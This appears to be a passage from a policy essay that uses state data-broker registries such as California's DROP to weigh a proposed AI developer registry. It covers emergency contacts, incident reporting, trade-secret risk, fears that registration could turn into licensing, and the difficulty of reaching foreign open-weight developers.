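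Both arguments seem right to me, and DROP is good evidence for both. It handles most of the work that Sherman complained about, which it could not do without a registry. But registration does not always lead to a second step, or lead to one quickly. California's first DROP deletions came about seven years after its registration law. Vermont, whose registration law is older, has only ordered a study of a deletion platform. Connecticut's legislature avoided this wait by putting the registry and the platform in the same law, and a legislature that wants an AI registry could likewise decide at the start what officials will do with it.

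### What an AI registry could support

An AI registry would have no equivalent of DROP because, although a broker can delete one person's data, a developer cannot exempt one resident from a model's risks. The registry would therefore be useful mainly to officials.

In an emergency, officials might need only the phone number from a developer's registration. If someone puts a stolen model up for sale on a Saturday night, officials need to reach a person at the developer who can confirm the theft and warn customers. New York's disclosure statement already requires contacts, but a number may not work if nobody has tested it since the last renewal. Officials could check the numbers with occasional test calls, which would cost almost nothing.

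A registry would also make incident reports more useful. McKernon and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration gives medical devices unique identifiers and collects reports of harm in a separate database. An AI office could do something similar if each registry entry named the earlier model the developer had started from. If one developer reported that users had found a way around its model's safeguards, the office could see which other models came from the same original and warn their developers. It could also ask developers that had reported no incidents to confirm there had been none.

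To check published safety plans, the office could use the FAccT study's method of starting with a complete list and looking for what is missing. With about ten developers, one person could do this in an afternoon. California has no such list, so that person would first have to work out which companies to check. It would be much harder to check whether a developer follows its plan, because the office would need auditors or internal records, just as CalPrivacy needs auditors to find out whether a "deleted" record is gone.

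Inspectors could use a list of developers and data centres to find sites, but the list would not give them the right to enter. A legislature would have to authorise inspections, as US law already does for nuclear manufacturers, and pay for engineers who understood what they were inspecting.

### Objections to an AI registry

Critics can fairly complain that officials would learn nothing new from a registry. The leading developers are well known, they publish safety frameworks, and federal agencies see some of their models before release. A developer that wants to hide will not register, so the office might spend its time collecting names its staff already know.

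This is a good objection to New York's present form, which has no field for models or training runs. It is less convincing against a form that covers planned runs, earlier models and chip suppliers, because developers keep much of that information private and state officials cannot count on learning it from the voluntary federal review.

Registration could also burden newcomers. Large companies have lawyers who watch for new filing duties, but a start-up may not learn of one until it is fined. The broker study gives this some support. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that subsidiaries of larger companies were more likely to publish figures on privacy requests. Brokers that published no figures averaged 391 employees, against 1,661 for the others, although that difference was not statistically significant.

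Filling in a registration form would cost an AI developer little compared with a training run, though fees and other duties could cost far more than the form. In California, the number of registered data brokers grew from 432 to 581 even as the fee rose from $400 in 2021 to $6,000 in 2026. This growth does not prove that the fee deterred nobody, because enforcement increased over the same period and the count omits companies that closed or never opened.

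The danger to trade secrets is harder to dismiss. A registry could put every leading developer's training plans, chip counts and data centre locations in one place, where a single theft would expose them all. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people.

Keeping the technical fields confidential and collecting fewer of them would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it. Hashing the data, as DROP does, would not work here because officials have to read a developer's compute figures. A legislature that wants officials to learn anything new from a registry has to accept some risk of theft. A form as short as New York's contains little worth stealing, but its brevity also makes it the most open to the complaint that officials already know what is on it.

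Some opponents fear that registration would turn into licensing, and supporters have given them reasons to. Hadfield and colleagues describe registration as "an important foundational step" if policymakers later want a licensing regime. They would also make it illegal to use an unregistered model and would remove developers from the registry for deceptive filings. A developer that lost its registration could no longer lawfully sell its model, so the power to remove developers would be much the same as the power to revoke a licence.

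The history of the broker laws supports part of this fear. California began with a short form and a small fee, then added a longer form, the deletion platform and audits. Vermont has added a bond requirement. But Texas and Oregon have kept fairly simple registries, and none of the six states makes brokers pass a test of merit before they can trade. California made its biggest additions through new statutes, which brokers had a chance to oppose.

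A registration law can stop officials from creating a licence on their own by requiring the office to accept every complete filing and leaving any order against a developer to a court. It can't stop a future legislature from creating one. Having no registry would not give developers much protection either, since the federal government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026 without one.

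### Where the comparison breaks down

The most visible failure of the broker registries was that hundreds of brokers were missing from one state's list or another. This is unlikely to recur with AI because frontier developers are few and well known.

An AI office would still have trouble with companies it knows well. Texas officials knew who Arity was and still have no ruling on whether it was a data broker. All 457 brokers in the comparison of published and filed figures had registered, and most of their figures did not match. The lessons about clear definitions and checking what companies file therefore apply to AI developers too. Each gap may also matter more on a short list, because one missing developer out of ten could have the most dangerous model.

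Brokers also benefit from obscurity, because people do not send deletion requests to a company they have never heard of. AI developers usually want publicity, because they need customers, investors and staff. The lesson that small fines leave companies with little reason to register therefore applies less strongly to them.

However, developers are open mainly about their products. A laboratory with no product to advertise, such as Safe Superintelligence, may find obscurity as convenient as a broker does, so the lesson about fines still applies to it.

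The timing of the harm also differs. A broker can sell the same person's data for years, so a late registration can still prevent later sales. An AI model can cause harm before its release if someone steals it during training or if it damages the developer's own systems, and registering it afterwards does not recover a stolen copy. California's late registration deadlines and slow fines for brokers are therefore a poor guide for regulating AI developers. The broader lesson about relying on companies to come forward matters more for AI, because more harm can happen while an AI office waits.

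The comparison is weakest for foreign developers. California has fined brokers from Texas, Massachusetts and Washington, and American courts can enforce those fines. A Chinese developer that posts a model's weights online may have no office, staff or bank account in the United States, so it could ignore a regulator's letter or fine. An order to withdraw the model would not achieve much either, because everyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

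The advice to build an outside list still applies, and it is easier to follow for an open model than for a secret one. Officials can download the model, test it and, if the law allows designation, put it on the registry themselves. They can also reach the American companies that host it. McKernon and colleagues propose a duty on customers, which would give a foreign developer with American customers some reason to file. It would do little to persuade a developer that gives its model away and does not care who uses it.
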